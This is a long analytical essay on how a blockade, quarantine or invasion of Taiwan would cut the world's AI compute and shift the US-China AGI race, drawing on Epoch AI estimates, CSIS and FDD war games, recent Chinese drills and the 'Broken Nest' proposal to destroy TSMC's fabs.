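Three months is probably more accurate than six. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Even three months could be too high, because Nvidia may record a sale when its chips reach a server maker, and some of those chips may still be in Taiwan when a crisis starts.

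The growth rate is also uncertain. With three months of chips in transit, the nine-month loss would be about 26% if the stock only doubled each year and about 46% if growth were at the top of its 90% interval. The value of t matters much less. Huawei made about 3% of the compute shipped in late 2025, and nearly all the rest depended on Taiwan, so t could be as high as 0.97. That would raise the nine-month loss only from 38% to 41%.

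These figures show how the loss of compute depends on turn length. A successful blockade at the start of a two-year turn in Intelligence Rising should leave developers with roughly three quarters less compute at the end of the turn than they would have had without it, so taking a point or two off an American company's research score is probably lenient. In a nine-month AI Futures game, the loss is about half as large and comes mostly near the end.

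### From lost compute to lost research

The table shows how much capacity would be missing on the final day, but AI developers use compute throughout the period. With three months of chips in transit, the total computing they could do over nine months would be about 17% lower, compared with a 38% loss of capacity on the final day. Over 24 months, the total would be about 58% lower, compared with a 77% loss on the final day. The final-day figure matters more if the decisive system needs one enormous training run at the end, and the total matters more if the system comes from many smaller experiments.

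AI developers could also make up for lost chips by taking over compute that others use. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran other companies' models, social media recommendations and other services.

Suppose a developer expected to have 15% of the world's compute in nine months, and the world then lost 38% of its capacity. The developer would need about 24% of what remained to have as much compute as it had expected. The US government could try to arrange this in an emergency, and large transfers already happen commercially. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI.

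This reserve of other users' chips is shrinking because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that start with 20% of the world's compute reach about 80% within five years. They would then have few other users to take chips from, so they would bear almost the full effect of losing Taiwan.

Chips also wear out. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because new chips arrive so quickly that the old ones hardly matter. If new chips stopped arriving, failures would start to matter, though probably not much in the first year, since AI hardware generally lasts several years.

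### How much China depends on Taiwan

China, which has the second-most computing power, also uses chips made in Taiwan. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is about an eighth or a seventh of the world total at the end of 2025.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Likely effect of losing Taiwan |
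|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Existing chips keep working, new ones stop |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Existing chips keep working, new ones mostly stop |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | Fabs in China can continue production |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | The United States might cut off access |

The number for rented chips is especially uncertain because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Smuggling is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

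China has much less computing power by a narrower measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% and that of five American companies at over 70%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. These omissions explain most of the difference from ChinaTalk's estimate.

Imported, smuggled and rented chips make up about two thirds of ChinaTalk's total for the compute available to China, and TSMC made nearly all of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) reports that TSMC also illicitly produced almost three million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, and that most or all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips may have used them. If all of them did, over 90% of that total originally came from Taiwan.

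After a loss of Taiwan, China would have to rely on its own fabs for new chips. In the middle scenario of the Council on Foreign Relations article, Huawei makes 400,000 AI chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. An aggressive scenario doubles all three numbers, but Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Memory is the immediate limit on Huawei's chip production. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because American export controls limit its access to high-bandwidth memory. A loss of TSMC would leave South Korea's memory makers without their main customers. If some of that memory reached China, Huawei could finish more chips than forecast.

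The number of chips made in China can overstate its progress. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But many domestic chips are weak. For example, ChinaTalk counts 470,000 chips from Alibaba's chip division, equivalent to only about 70,000 H100s.

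China's dependence also changes with American export policy. According to an estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations article, if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make for itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. The article opposes such sales because they would help Chinese developers catch up. Stratechery supports them, and would even let Huawei buy from TSMC, so that China would have more to lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped working. Both effects are real, so strict controls protect the American lead but also reduce what China would lose from an attack on the fabs.

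### Who would end up ahead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt AI in the West much more than in China, and might even reverse the West's advantage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, treats this as less certain. It notes that China would lose foreign chips too, while the United States would still have its larger stock, TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make.

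For new chips, the first view is plausible. In the last quarter of 2025, the four big American designers shipped about 4.4 million H100-equivalents and Huawei shipped 132,000. The American companies would need to keep only about 3% of their supply to match Huawei. If they kept 10%, they would add more than three times as much compute as Huawei. But they might keep almost nothing at first, because even dies made in Arizona have needed packaging in Taiwan. China could then be the only country adding AI chips in large numbers.

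China would still start far behind. If Huawei reached the aggressive 2027 target of four million chips a year, and each matched the specifications of the 910C, its best current chip, it would add about 3.1 million H100-equivalents a year. China's gap with the rest of the world was about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If no new AI chips arrived anywhere outside China, closing that gap would take four to five years, or about 14 years if the gap tripled in 2026 along with the total stock. Huawei could grow faster than this, but the chips it planned for 2026 are less powerful than the 910C.

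A war might widen the American lead at first. If China lost all the compute it rents abroad, its total would fall from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. The rest of the world would then have ten times as much compute as China, up from about six times. China therefore looks unlikely to overtake the United States in total compute for several years after a loss of Taiwan, unless the United States also lost many of its data centres.

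China might still see a benefit in stopping the American lead from growing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says China has enough chips to match an American training run on about 100,000 processors, and possibly runs on 300,000 to 500,000. If current trends continue, a single leading model will need millions of processors by 2030. A freeze in chip supply could keep training runs at a scale where China can compete by concentrating its resources.

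The best chips would also stop improving. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nvidia's best chip will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. That forecast depends on TSMC making the new Nvidia chips. A runner-up that expects to be hopelessly behind in two years may find a sixfold disadvantage in compute acceptable if the gap stops growing.

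### Recovery time and the delay to AI

Published estimates of the recovery time vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. These estimates measure different things, since another company might learn to make equally advanced chips within 20 months and still take far longer to replace the quantity that Taiwan produces.

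TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He expected the company's $52–56 billion of investment that year to add almost nothing to supply in 2026, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. TSMC can use its engineers and suppliers in Taiwan to help build these fabs, but it might not be able to after a war. So two to three years is probably close to the minimum for replacing a large part of Taiwan's output with new fabs.

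AI could recover sooner than the rest of the electronics industry. AI companies need only a small share of the world's advanced dies and could outbid phone makers for them. Since packaging is the tighter constraint, new packaging plants would do more for AI in the short term than new fabs. The 15-year estimate therefore seems much too long for AI. But AI chip designers would still have to adapt their chips to another company's process, which takes years, according to Stratechery.

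*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is the most detailed published attempt to connect a Taiwan war with AI timelines. It gives a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, assuming the world is on course for AGI that is cheap enough to transform the economy. Most of that risk comes from Taiwan. Six expert forecasters had put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14% over five years, which the paper extends to 36% over 15 years. It then adjusts upward because progress toward AGI would give countries more reason to fight.

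The paper gives a 75% chance that such a war, if it happens, would delay this kind of AGI past 2042. Multiplying that by the chance of war gives a 30% chance that war causes AGI to miss the date. The reasoning is that TSMC made all the advanced AI chips, its competitors had no spare capacity, and moving a design to another fab would take years.

The 75% figure is the chance of missing the 2043 deadline and gives little indication of how long the delay would be. According to the paper, if AGI of this kind arrives before 2043, it will probably arrive in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. The paper recommends much lower numbers for anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years. It also says a war would cause a delay only if it came before the world had enough hardware.

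A simple calculation shows how much this last condition matters. Suppose the stock would have tripled every year, but Taiwan's 90% of the additions disappears while the other 10% keeps growing as planned. If a decisive system needs twice today's stock, developers would have to wait about 26 months instead of 8. If it needs ten times today's stock, they would have to wait about 49 months instead of 25. The delay in both cases is between one and a half and two years. If today's stock is already enough, there is no delay. The example leaves out chips in transit and any recovery, and the remaining suppliers might well struggle to grow that fast during a war.

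### When Taiwan matters most and least

Taiwan matters most when the decisive system is at least a year or two away, the stock of useful chips is small and companies are adding compute quickly. The stock could be small because AI is at an early stage, somebody has destroyed data centres or a new technique has made the old chips obsolete.

The effect would stop growing once chip supply recovered. In the illustrative example with constant additions, suppose Taiwan's production is lost for 24 months and then returns to normal. The loss is 53% if the decisive system arrives at the end of those 24 months, about 28% if it arrives after five years, and 16% after ten. A Taiwan crisis would therefore do the most damage to an AI project due to finish at about the time chip supply recovered.

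Losing Taiwan would matter least if AGI were only months away, because developers would keep installing chips that had already left the island and could take more compute from other users. If China were behind, it would have the clearest evidence of this when an American company was about to succeed, but by then cutting off chips would hardly slow that company. To have much effect, China would have to act a year or more earlier, when it would be far less certain that AGI was coming.

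A late attack could still be useful if building the first AGI did not decide the race. The United States might need millions more chips to run enough copies of it to transform its economy or its armed forces. In that case, T should measure the time until large-scale use, which could come much later than the first AGI.

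## Blockade and quarantine as moves

China could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any fabs by controlling the ships and aircraft the island depends on. In a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would control traffic to Taiwan and present this as ordinary law enforcement. In a blockade, China would use or threaten military force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving the island.

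In law, a blockade is an act of war, and the state that imposes one has to apply it to every country's ships. A quarantine can be selective, as in 1962, when the United States set out to stop only offensive weapons from reaching Cuba. China could call almost anything it did a domestic matter, since it claims Taiwan as a province and the United States doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), a CSIS study of blockade war games, concludes that this leaves Washington in a weak legal position.

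### The first days

In *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, Freymann (2026) describes how a quarantine might begin. Dozens of coast guard ships start what Beijing calls customs inspections outside Taiwan's main ports, and Chinese aviation officials demand the manifests of flights to and from the island. Nearly all shipping companies and airlines obey at once, because their insurers would not cover them if they resisted. Soon almost every ship and plane has to stop in Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait, before going on to its destination. Beijing bans weapons, parts that Taiwan could use to make weapons, and American military advisers. Most other goods, including chips, can pass.

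In Cancian's version, China declares an exclusion zone around Taiwan and orders every ship entering it to stop first at a Chinese port for inspection. The coast guard and the maritime militia, a force of civilian boats that works with the military, try to seize ships that refuse. If a crew ignores them, a boarding team lands on the deck by helicopter.

The shipping experts the CSIS team interviewed all expected commercial lines to follow China's instructions. Nearly all charter contracts contain a clause that cancels insurance in the affected area if fighting breaks out between any two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and the United States. Even without that clause, insurers tend to charge 3% to 4% of a ship's value on a route that loses 1% of its ships, and private cover breaks down before losses reach 10%.

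Freymann and CSIS both think shipowners would obey China, but Freymann expects ships to go through Fujian and still reach Taiwan, while in the CSIS games normal shipping to Taiwan stops. Much of the difference probably depends on Taiwan's response, since CSIS assumed that it would resist. If Taipei lets in ships that have stopped in Fujian, it keeps receiving fuel and can keep its fabs running, but it accepts Chinese control of its borders. If it refuses, it has to rely on its stockpiles and whatever friendly governments can bring in.

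Those governments would need their own ships. In the CSIS games, ordinary freighters unload in Japan, and ships under Taiwanese or American control carry the cargo through Japanese waters to Yonaguni, the last island in the chain, then across about 100 kilometres of open sea to Taiwan. Some trade with mainland China might also continue, since the mainland supplies 37% of Taiwan's non-energy imports and Chinese manufacturers want Taiwan's chips. Cancian assumes China would leave this trade alone while it was only boarding ships, and that a wider war would end the trade completely.

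### From missing fuel to idle fabs

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. The table combines FDD's figures for how Taiwan generates its electricity with the fuel stocks and results from the CSIS study.

| Fuel | Share of electricity | Stock at normal use | Electricity left once it runs out |
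|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Almost half | 12 days | About 50% |
| Coal | About 30% | 45 days | About 20% |
| Oil | Very small | 146 days | About 16% |

In the games, natural gas ran out after about ten days. Coal lasted seven weeks according to the study and nine according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), where the researchers presented their results. The oil reserve is less useful than it looks because only about 1% of Taiwan's oil goes to generating electricity, though private generators could burn more.

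Gas is by far the easiest fuel to cut off. It arrives as a very cold liquid in specialised tankers, and it is hard to store. The stock in the table implies that Taiwan uses about 83 million cubic metres a day, roughly what one large tanker brings. China would therefore need to turn back only about one ship a day to cut Taiwan's electricity by half within two weeks. Cancian expects Taiwan to have only two gas tankers of its own in 2028.

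The government would start by asking people to use less power. In the CSIS model, voluntary measures such as switching off outdoor signs reduce demand by 4%, and compulsory ones reduce it by another 5%. These cuts are far too small to make up for the lost gas, so factories would have to go without power.

Fabs run day and night, and even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside. While half of the electricity remains, the government could protect the fabs by cutting off other industries, but it could not do so once coal runs out. CSIS estimates that 20% of normal electricity is enough only for emergency services, and Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) notes that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. So the fabs might run for about two months after the last fuel delivery, or the government might close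 them within two weeks to save power for homes.

Taiwan's real position is slightly worse than in the model, because the researchers assumed that its last nuclear plant would stay open. The plant, which provided 6% of Taiwan's generating capacity, closed in May 2025 as they were finishing the study.

### Why chips and gas call for different measures

China could deprive AI developers of chips by stopping finished chips from leaving Taiwan or by stopping fuel and materials from reaching the fabs. The first is harder, mainly because chips weigh so little.

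Chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If each accounts for 2 kilograms of cargo, including packing, the whole quarter's supply would weigh 9,000 tonnes. A C-17, a large American military transport plane, can deliver about 40 tons, so two or three flights a day could carry all of it. Cancian calculates that supplying Taiwan's people at subsistence level would take 860 flights a day. Even that airlift might leave electricity at 20% of normal, because coal and oil are heavy and ordinary cargo planes can't carry liquefied gas.

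China's coast guard could turn back one gas tanker a day without firing a shot, but to stop chip exports, China would have to control every airport. Commercial airlines would probably hand over their cargo lists, as Freymann expects, and Beijing could then hold back any shipment it chose. But if the US Air Force flew the chips out, China would have to shoot at American aircraft or let them leave. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice during the Berlin airlift of 1948–49. It harassed the planes, then backed off after some crashes and deaths.

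Smugglers could get some chips out too. The CSIS team rejected the low, hard-to-detect boats that drug traffickers use as a way to supply Taiwan, because each carries only about five tons. But at 2 kilograms a chip, a five-ton load is more than 2,000 chips, which is a valuable cargo. Moving a quarter's supply would still take about 2,000 trips.

Chips can leave Taiwan by air, so if Beijing wanted to slow American AI, blocking the island's fuel imports would work better than blocking its chip exports. An airlift couldn't replace the natural gas Taiwan uses to generate electricity, and fabs can't run without power. But a fuel blockade would also cut off China's own chip buyers, whereas checks on exports would let Beijing decide who gets chips. Fabs also need a steady supply of chemicals, industrial gases and spare parts. Planes could bring in light parts, but bulk materials go by sea, and Chinese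 inspectors could easily decide that some of them had military uses.

### The CSIS blockade games

Two sets of games from 2025 explored how a crisis like this might unfold. Neither was about AGI, and no team in either was trying to build it or stop a rival from building it.

The larger set is the 26 games behind the CSIS study, all set in 2028. The designers gave each side four levels of force.

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
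|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia seize ships without opening fire | Taiwan's forces stay in or near its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan fires on forces that board or attack merchant ships |
| 3 | Missiles and aircraft openly attack ships at sea | American forces join in, but only inside the exclusion zone |
| 4 | China attacks Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan | American forces also strike outside the zone, including mainland China |

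In 21 of the games, the designers fixed both levels in advance and concentrated on combinations in which the sides were fairly evenly matched. They also changed one assumption at a time, such as keeping Japan out or having Taiwan arrange for more ships and crews beforehand. In the other five games, which were free play, the teams chose their own levels. (The launch presentation lists 19 games with fixed levels, but only 21 fits the total of 26.)

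The fixed games covered 20 weeks. For each week, the researchers worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got past the Chinese forces, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and economy. The players saw the results and then decided what to do the next week. CSIS recorded the losses, the cargo that arrived and the effects on Taiwan, but didn't declare winners.

As a baseline, the researchers calculated how much electricity Taiwan would have if nothing got through. With ordinary stocks, electricity fell to 20% of normal in week nine. With larger stocks and other preparations, it was still at 80% in week eight. If Taiwan had instead moved further towards green energy, it had fallen to 20% by week eight, because that plan gave up coal and nuclear power and relied heavily on gas.

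How many ships got through the blockade depended on which forces were fighting. Taiwan could defeat China's coast guard and militia by itself if it was willing to use its armed forces. It did much worse once China used submarines and mines, which destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan even when the United States sent munitions. When American forces fought too, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, but often with huge losses.

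The launch presentation described one of these games, in which China attacked ships at sea and American forces escorted convoys. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level but recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks. Taiwan and the United States lost over 100 merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Even this fairly successful defence would have seriously interrupted chip supply, because the fabs could hardly have run normally with so little electricity. More convoys did little to help if China also bombed the power grid.

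The five free-play games lasted only five weeks each but involved more people. The designers told the China team to bring Taiwan under its control with the least possible harm to Chinese forces and the Taiwanese economy. They told the other teams to preserve the status quo with the fewest losses. Players were reluctant to escalate, but in most games they answered what they saw as escalation with a small step of their own. In two of the five, these steps escalated into a general war in which American missiles struck the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles struck Guam and Japan. In others, the teams limited the violence.

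The fixed games help explain why. At most levels, one side was doing badly and could improve its position by using more force. If China only boards ships, Taiwan can beat the boarders by sending its navy. China can then switch to submarines, which Taiwan can't handle alone, so the United States has to join the fighting or let Taiwan give in.

The electricity results are the most reliable part of the study because they rest mainly on known fuel stocks and consumption. The rate of escalation is much less certain. Two general wars in five games are too few to estimate a probability, and the study left out any American counter-blockade of Chinese trade as well as nuclear weapons, whose inclusion might have made the players more careful. The games still give reason to doubt that a blockade would be an easy and safe option for Beijing, since almost every scenario had casualties, which ran into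 the thousands even at the lower levels of escalation.

### The "Energy Siege" exercise

In the summer of 2025, FDD and a research centre at National Chengchi University in Taipei ran an exercise called Energy Siege. Its five teams represented China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners, and the exercise focused on pressure short of war.

In the first of the three scenarios, the China team avoided dramatic moves. It persuaded Qatar, a major gas supplier, to consider delaying deliveries to Taiwan, spread rumours about blackouts and fuel hoarding, and got into the power grid's control systems. Coast guard patrols gradually turned into an undeclared quarantine of energy supplies, and no government confronted China directly. The Taiwan team warned important customers that continued pressure could cause a chip shortage. The American team offered to replace the missing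 gas in return for Taiwanese investment, and the players discussed more chip factories in the United States.

The second scenario assumed a stronger American response, with warships escorting gas tankers to Taiwan. The Taiwan team halved electricity generation, gave priority to homes and essential services, and suspended most industrial use. One player objected that Taiwan would be "sacrificing the engine to keep the lights on". The team expected export industries to be preparing to shut down by day seven.

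In the third scenario, the United States and its allies issued a joint statement but sent no escorts. Taiwan's leaders eventually had to choose between powering hospitals, schools and homes or chip makers such as TSMC. Closing the fabs would keep people safe for longer but spread the crisis to every country that buys Taiwan's chips. The American team's only dedicated plan for Taiwan's energy was to give chip-related factories priority for American gas, which left civilians exposed. Taipei and Washington could therefore disagree about the fabs despite being on the same side.

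The choice might be less stark in practice. The Taiwan team planned to escort up to one gas tanker and two coal ships into port each day. Taiwan normally uses about one large tanker of gas a day, so if the escorts worked, the government might need only modest cuts. The team's fallback was to reduce industrial power by at least 5%. The choice would become extreme if the escorts failed for weeks.

FDD suggests that TSMC sign its own long-term contracts for American gas, to give Washington more reason to keep the supply going. Even if that worked, the ships would still have to reach Taiwan's three main gas terminals, which are all on the west coast facing China.

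The organisers decided in advance whether the United States would send escorts, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. The players thought a fall in chip production was the most likely trigger for wider US intervention, which gives a cautious Chinese government a good reason to leave the fabs alone.

### Who has to escalate

Freymann's argument relies on that kind of caution. Under a quarantine like the one he describes, American companies keep receiving their AI chips. It doesn't automatically break any supply chain, and it isn't a traditional attack. To end the quarantine, Washington has to do something more dangerous than China has done so far, such as sending warships to protect merchant vessels. This is what he means by putting "the burden of escalation" on the United States.

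In his view, accepting the quarantine would be a disaster too. Taiwan could no longer import weapons and would slowly lose its ability to resist. Beijing could restrict chip exports whenever it liked and refuse exit visas to TSMC's engineers and their families. The United States could threaten to disable the fabs, but carrying out the threat would cause a financial panic. If China succeeded, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines would have to worry about the same treatment.

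Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, made a similar point at the launch of the CSIS study. He said a quarantine would give China more room for manoeuvre than a blockade, and that Beijing could justify a quarantine by citing violations of Chinese law, including any related to making or exporting chips.

Part of the argument depends on markets staying calm, which Freymann himself doubts. He thinks insurers might suspend cover for the surrounding seas and that even a hint of trouble at Taiwan's fabs could make technology shares fall sharply. A quarantine designed to leave trade alone could disrupt it anyway, and Beijing would get much of the blame.

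Taiwan and the United States could also force China to decide whether to escalate. If Taiwan's navy drove off the boarding parties, China would have to give up or start sinking ships, although Taiwan would have fired first. American military flights carrying chips would put China in a worse position, because it would have to attack unarmed planes to stop them. Freymann prefers responses in other areas, such as closer military cooperation with Taiwan and tariffs that allies could raise gradually to reduce their imports from China.

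The newsletter Doomberg (2026), in *Flipping the Script*, disputes Freymann's view of the chips. It argues that China will wait to move on Taiwan until it has caught up in chipmaking. Beijing would then no longer need TSMC's fabs, but Washington would still depend on them, so the fabs would give Beijing leverage.

If this is right, a quarantine becomes more dangerous for the United States, because China could cut off the chips with little harm to its own AI industry. But an AGI race becomes less likely to lead to a quarantine, since a country that has closed the gap has less need to slow its rivals down. The timing also looks doubtful. Huawei's output is so far behind Nvidia's that China could be waiting a long time, and a government that feared an American AGI within a few years might not think it had that long.

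### China's recent drills

China has practised most parts of a blockade in public. It surrounded Taiwan with exercises in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taipei. It rehearsed a blockade again in October 2024. An exercise in April 2025 simulated attacks on ports and energy sites, particularly gas terminals, according to Cancian.

In December 2025, China's Justice Mission 2025 exercise simulated a blockade of Taiwan's major port cities. Freymann counts 14 coast guard vessels and 18 warships in the exercise. Weeks later, China gathered thousands of fishing boats in the East China Sea into barriers more than 200 miles long, and cargo ships had to zigzag through them. The fishing boats matter because a quarantine would need many civilian vessels acting together.

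China neither named nor announced its next big exercise. In early November 2026, its military and coast guard had more than 100 vessels at sea in the region at one point, a senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters. The official believed the naval deployment was larger than Justice Mission 2025 (Lee and Blanchard, 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*). Fleets from three of China's regional commands took part, which suggested to the official that China was rehearsing both a blockade of Taiwan and wider operations in the western Pacific. Taiwan's defence minister spoke of "area denial" drills, in which forces practise keeping other countries' forces out. China said its aircraft carrier was on a routine exercise.

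Much of this account comes from one anonymous official whose government has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. Independent tracking supports parts of it. Taiwanese defence ministry figures in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) show that an average of 7.7 Chinese naval vessels a day operated around the island in November, the highest monthly average of the year. Chinese military aircraft made 294 flights near Taiwan that month, also the most in any month of 2026, though 27% fewer than in November 2025.

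The coast guard's movements may be more relevant to a quarantine. On 12 and 30 November, Chinese coast guard ships carried out what Connell describes as law-enforcement patrols in Taiwan's exclusive economic zone east of the island, the side where relief ships from Japan would arrive. If China can make such patrols look normal in peacetime, the first day of a real quarantine will be harder to recognise.

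None of this activity was visibly connected to AI. The drills show that China is getting better at the operations a blockade requires, but not whether its leaders have decided to impose one.

### What an approaching AGI would change

Both 2025 games assumed that China could take its time. FDD's China team wanted to exhaust Taiwan, and the CSIS players had orders to keep costs low. Freymann describes Xi as moving methodically towards a deadline of 2049. If Beijing believed that the United States would have AGI in two years, the slow approach would have a flaw, because a quarantine that lets chips through does nothing to slow American AI.

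China would then have to stop the chips, either at the airports or by cutting off fuel. But a quarantine is so awkward for Washington to oppose because it lets chips through. If the fabs shut down, the United States and most other advanced economies would have a clear injury to respond to, and FDD's players expected such a loss to bring in outside powers. A quarantine that lets chips through therefore shifts the burden of escalation onto Washington but is of little use in an AI race, while stopping the chips would shift much of that burden back to Beijing.

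China might still benefit from threatening to stop chip shipments. It could start with a mild quarantine to control traffic in and out of Taiwan, then offer to keep the chips moving in return for limits on American AI or access to the best processors. The more American developers still needed new hardware, the more China would gain.

A quarantine would give everyone less warning than an invasion, because it doesn't require a visible build-up of troops and landing craft, and China already has large numbers of ships near Taiwan several times a year. Washington might know that its own laboratories were close to a breakthrough and still misjudge when Beijing would find out and decide to act.

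Washington would also have to act before American AI companies ran short of chips. Taiwan's gas would run out in about ten days, so Washington would have to decide on convoys almost immediately, though Cancian thinks it would have time to spend a week or two assembling a coalition before using force. The companies would not be short yet, because about three months' worth of chips would already be on the way to data centres. If China cut off only the fuel, and chips kept leaving until the fabs closed, the companies would notice the shortage between three and five months after the last fuel delivery.

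Cost is the hardest of these to judge. Cancian cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade without lethal force would cost the world economy $2 trillion in a year. Bloomberg estimates $5 trillion for a blockade that leads to sanctions and $10 trillion for a war between China and the United States. China would probably suffer more than any country except Taiwan. In ordinary times these losses are a strong reason to hold back, but a government that expected AGI to give its rival permanent military superiority might accept them, particularly if it thought they would be temporary.

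The same belief would make Washington willing to risk more to keep Taiwan's fabs open, unless American developers already had enough chips to finish. Washington could then wait longer for more chips, but it would still have to decide what to do about 23 million people without power.

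## Seizing the fabs or making them useless

A blockade leaves TSMC's factories standing, but an invasion would force several governments to decide what should happen to them. China could want the fabs for its own AI companies, or just want to stop American companies from getting chips from them.

AI exercises often merge the motives of gaining compute and denying it to rivals. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising recalled that when China took over the fabs in a game, it did so mainly to gain compute, but it restarted them in only some of those games. In the rest, the invasion helped China in the AI race only by setting American companies back.

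China's motive also determines whether denial can protect Taiwan. Denial means making the fabs useless to an opponent by destroying or disabling them, or by removing their staff and supplies. This would prevent China from running the fabs, but it would give China what it wanted if its aim were to slow American AI.

### What a captured fab needs to run

Soldiers can occupy a fab, but most of what keeps it running comes from somewhere else.

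| What the fab needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Skilled staff | TSMC's workforce in Taiwan and hundreds of foreign engineers |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, parts and servicing | ASML in the Netherlands |
| Machines that deposit thin layers and find defects | Mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States |
| Chip design software | Mainly the United States and Europe |
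| Light-sensitive coatings and other special chemicals | Mainly Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory to complete an AI chip | Mainly South Korea |
| Electricity | Taiwanese power stations that burn imported fuel |

Pham and Scholten argue in *The Chain of Peace* (2026) that these foreign inputs make conquest pointless. A conqueror can farm captured land or pump its oil, but no country can make advanced chips alone. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, they write, China would have a strong incentive to invade, because it could take over the fabs and reach the frontier of chipmaking in one step.

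ASML's machines would probably fail early. They need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to sources in a May 2024 Bloomberg report republished by TechCentral. Each machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million.

China would also need the staff to cooperate. In *Silicon Hegemon*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Collins and Erickson (2023) point out that forcing people to do a job well is much harder than frightening them out of doing something. TSMC's workers could refuse to work for Beijing or stop taking the extreme care that chipmaking requires, and even a small drop in effort could devastate output.

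Taiwanese officials have used this argument for years. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that even if China got hold of the "golden hen", the hen would lay no golden eggs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the factory inoperable. Both men had an interest in discouraging an attack, but outside analysts mostly agree with them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that without American machinery China could not maintain the existing equipment, let alone keep up with competitors. Domino Theory also says that seizing TSMC would destroy it.

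Analysts disagree more about how long foreign suppliers would stay away. The Council on Foreign Relations article assumes that Washington could simply forbid American companies to help. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expect sanctions but doubt that governments could sustain measures that hurt everyone's economy. China might then get some production lines running again after a year or two. A book chapter by Collins, Erickson and Pottinger (2024) expects industrialised democracies to face severe economic trouble whether China revives the captured fabs or Western sanctions keep them idle.

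Even a working fab would help Chinese AI less than players might expect. TSMC's fabs would give China better dies, but the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that already limits Huawei would remain unless South Korea agreed to sell more. In an AGI race, China needs large numbers of finished AI chips before the race ends. That is much less likely than getting a few wafers out of a captured fab, and the chance is close to zero if the race will end within a year. A two-year turn in Intelligence Rising makes a restart more believable, though the facilitator still has to assume that several foreign suppliers give in.

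### The "Broken Nest" proposal

The best-known argument for threatening to destroy the fabs is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in a journal of the US Army War College. It was the college's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to DatacenterDynamics. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole under a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that the army aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore look for a way to deter an attack that doesn't depend on an American threat to fight.

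They propose making Taiwan "unwantable". Taiwan and the United States would plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, and would make sure Beijing knew it. Chinese industry relied heavily on TSMC, and only 6% of the chips China used in 2020 were made domestically. Losing the rest during a war would halt much of China's high-tech industry, and the damage would last for years. The Communist Party would have Taiwan but fail to deliver the growth and stability on which its legitimacy depends.

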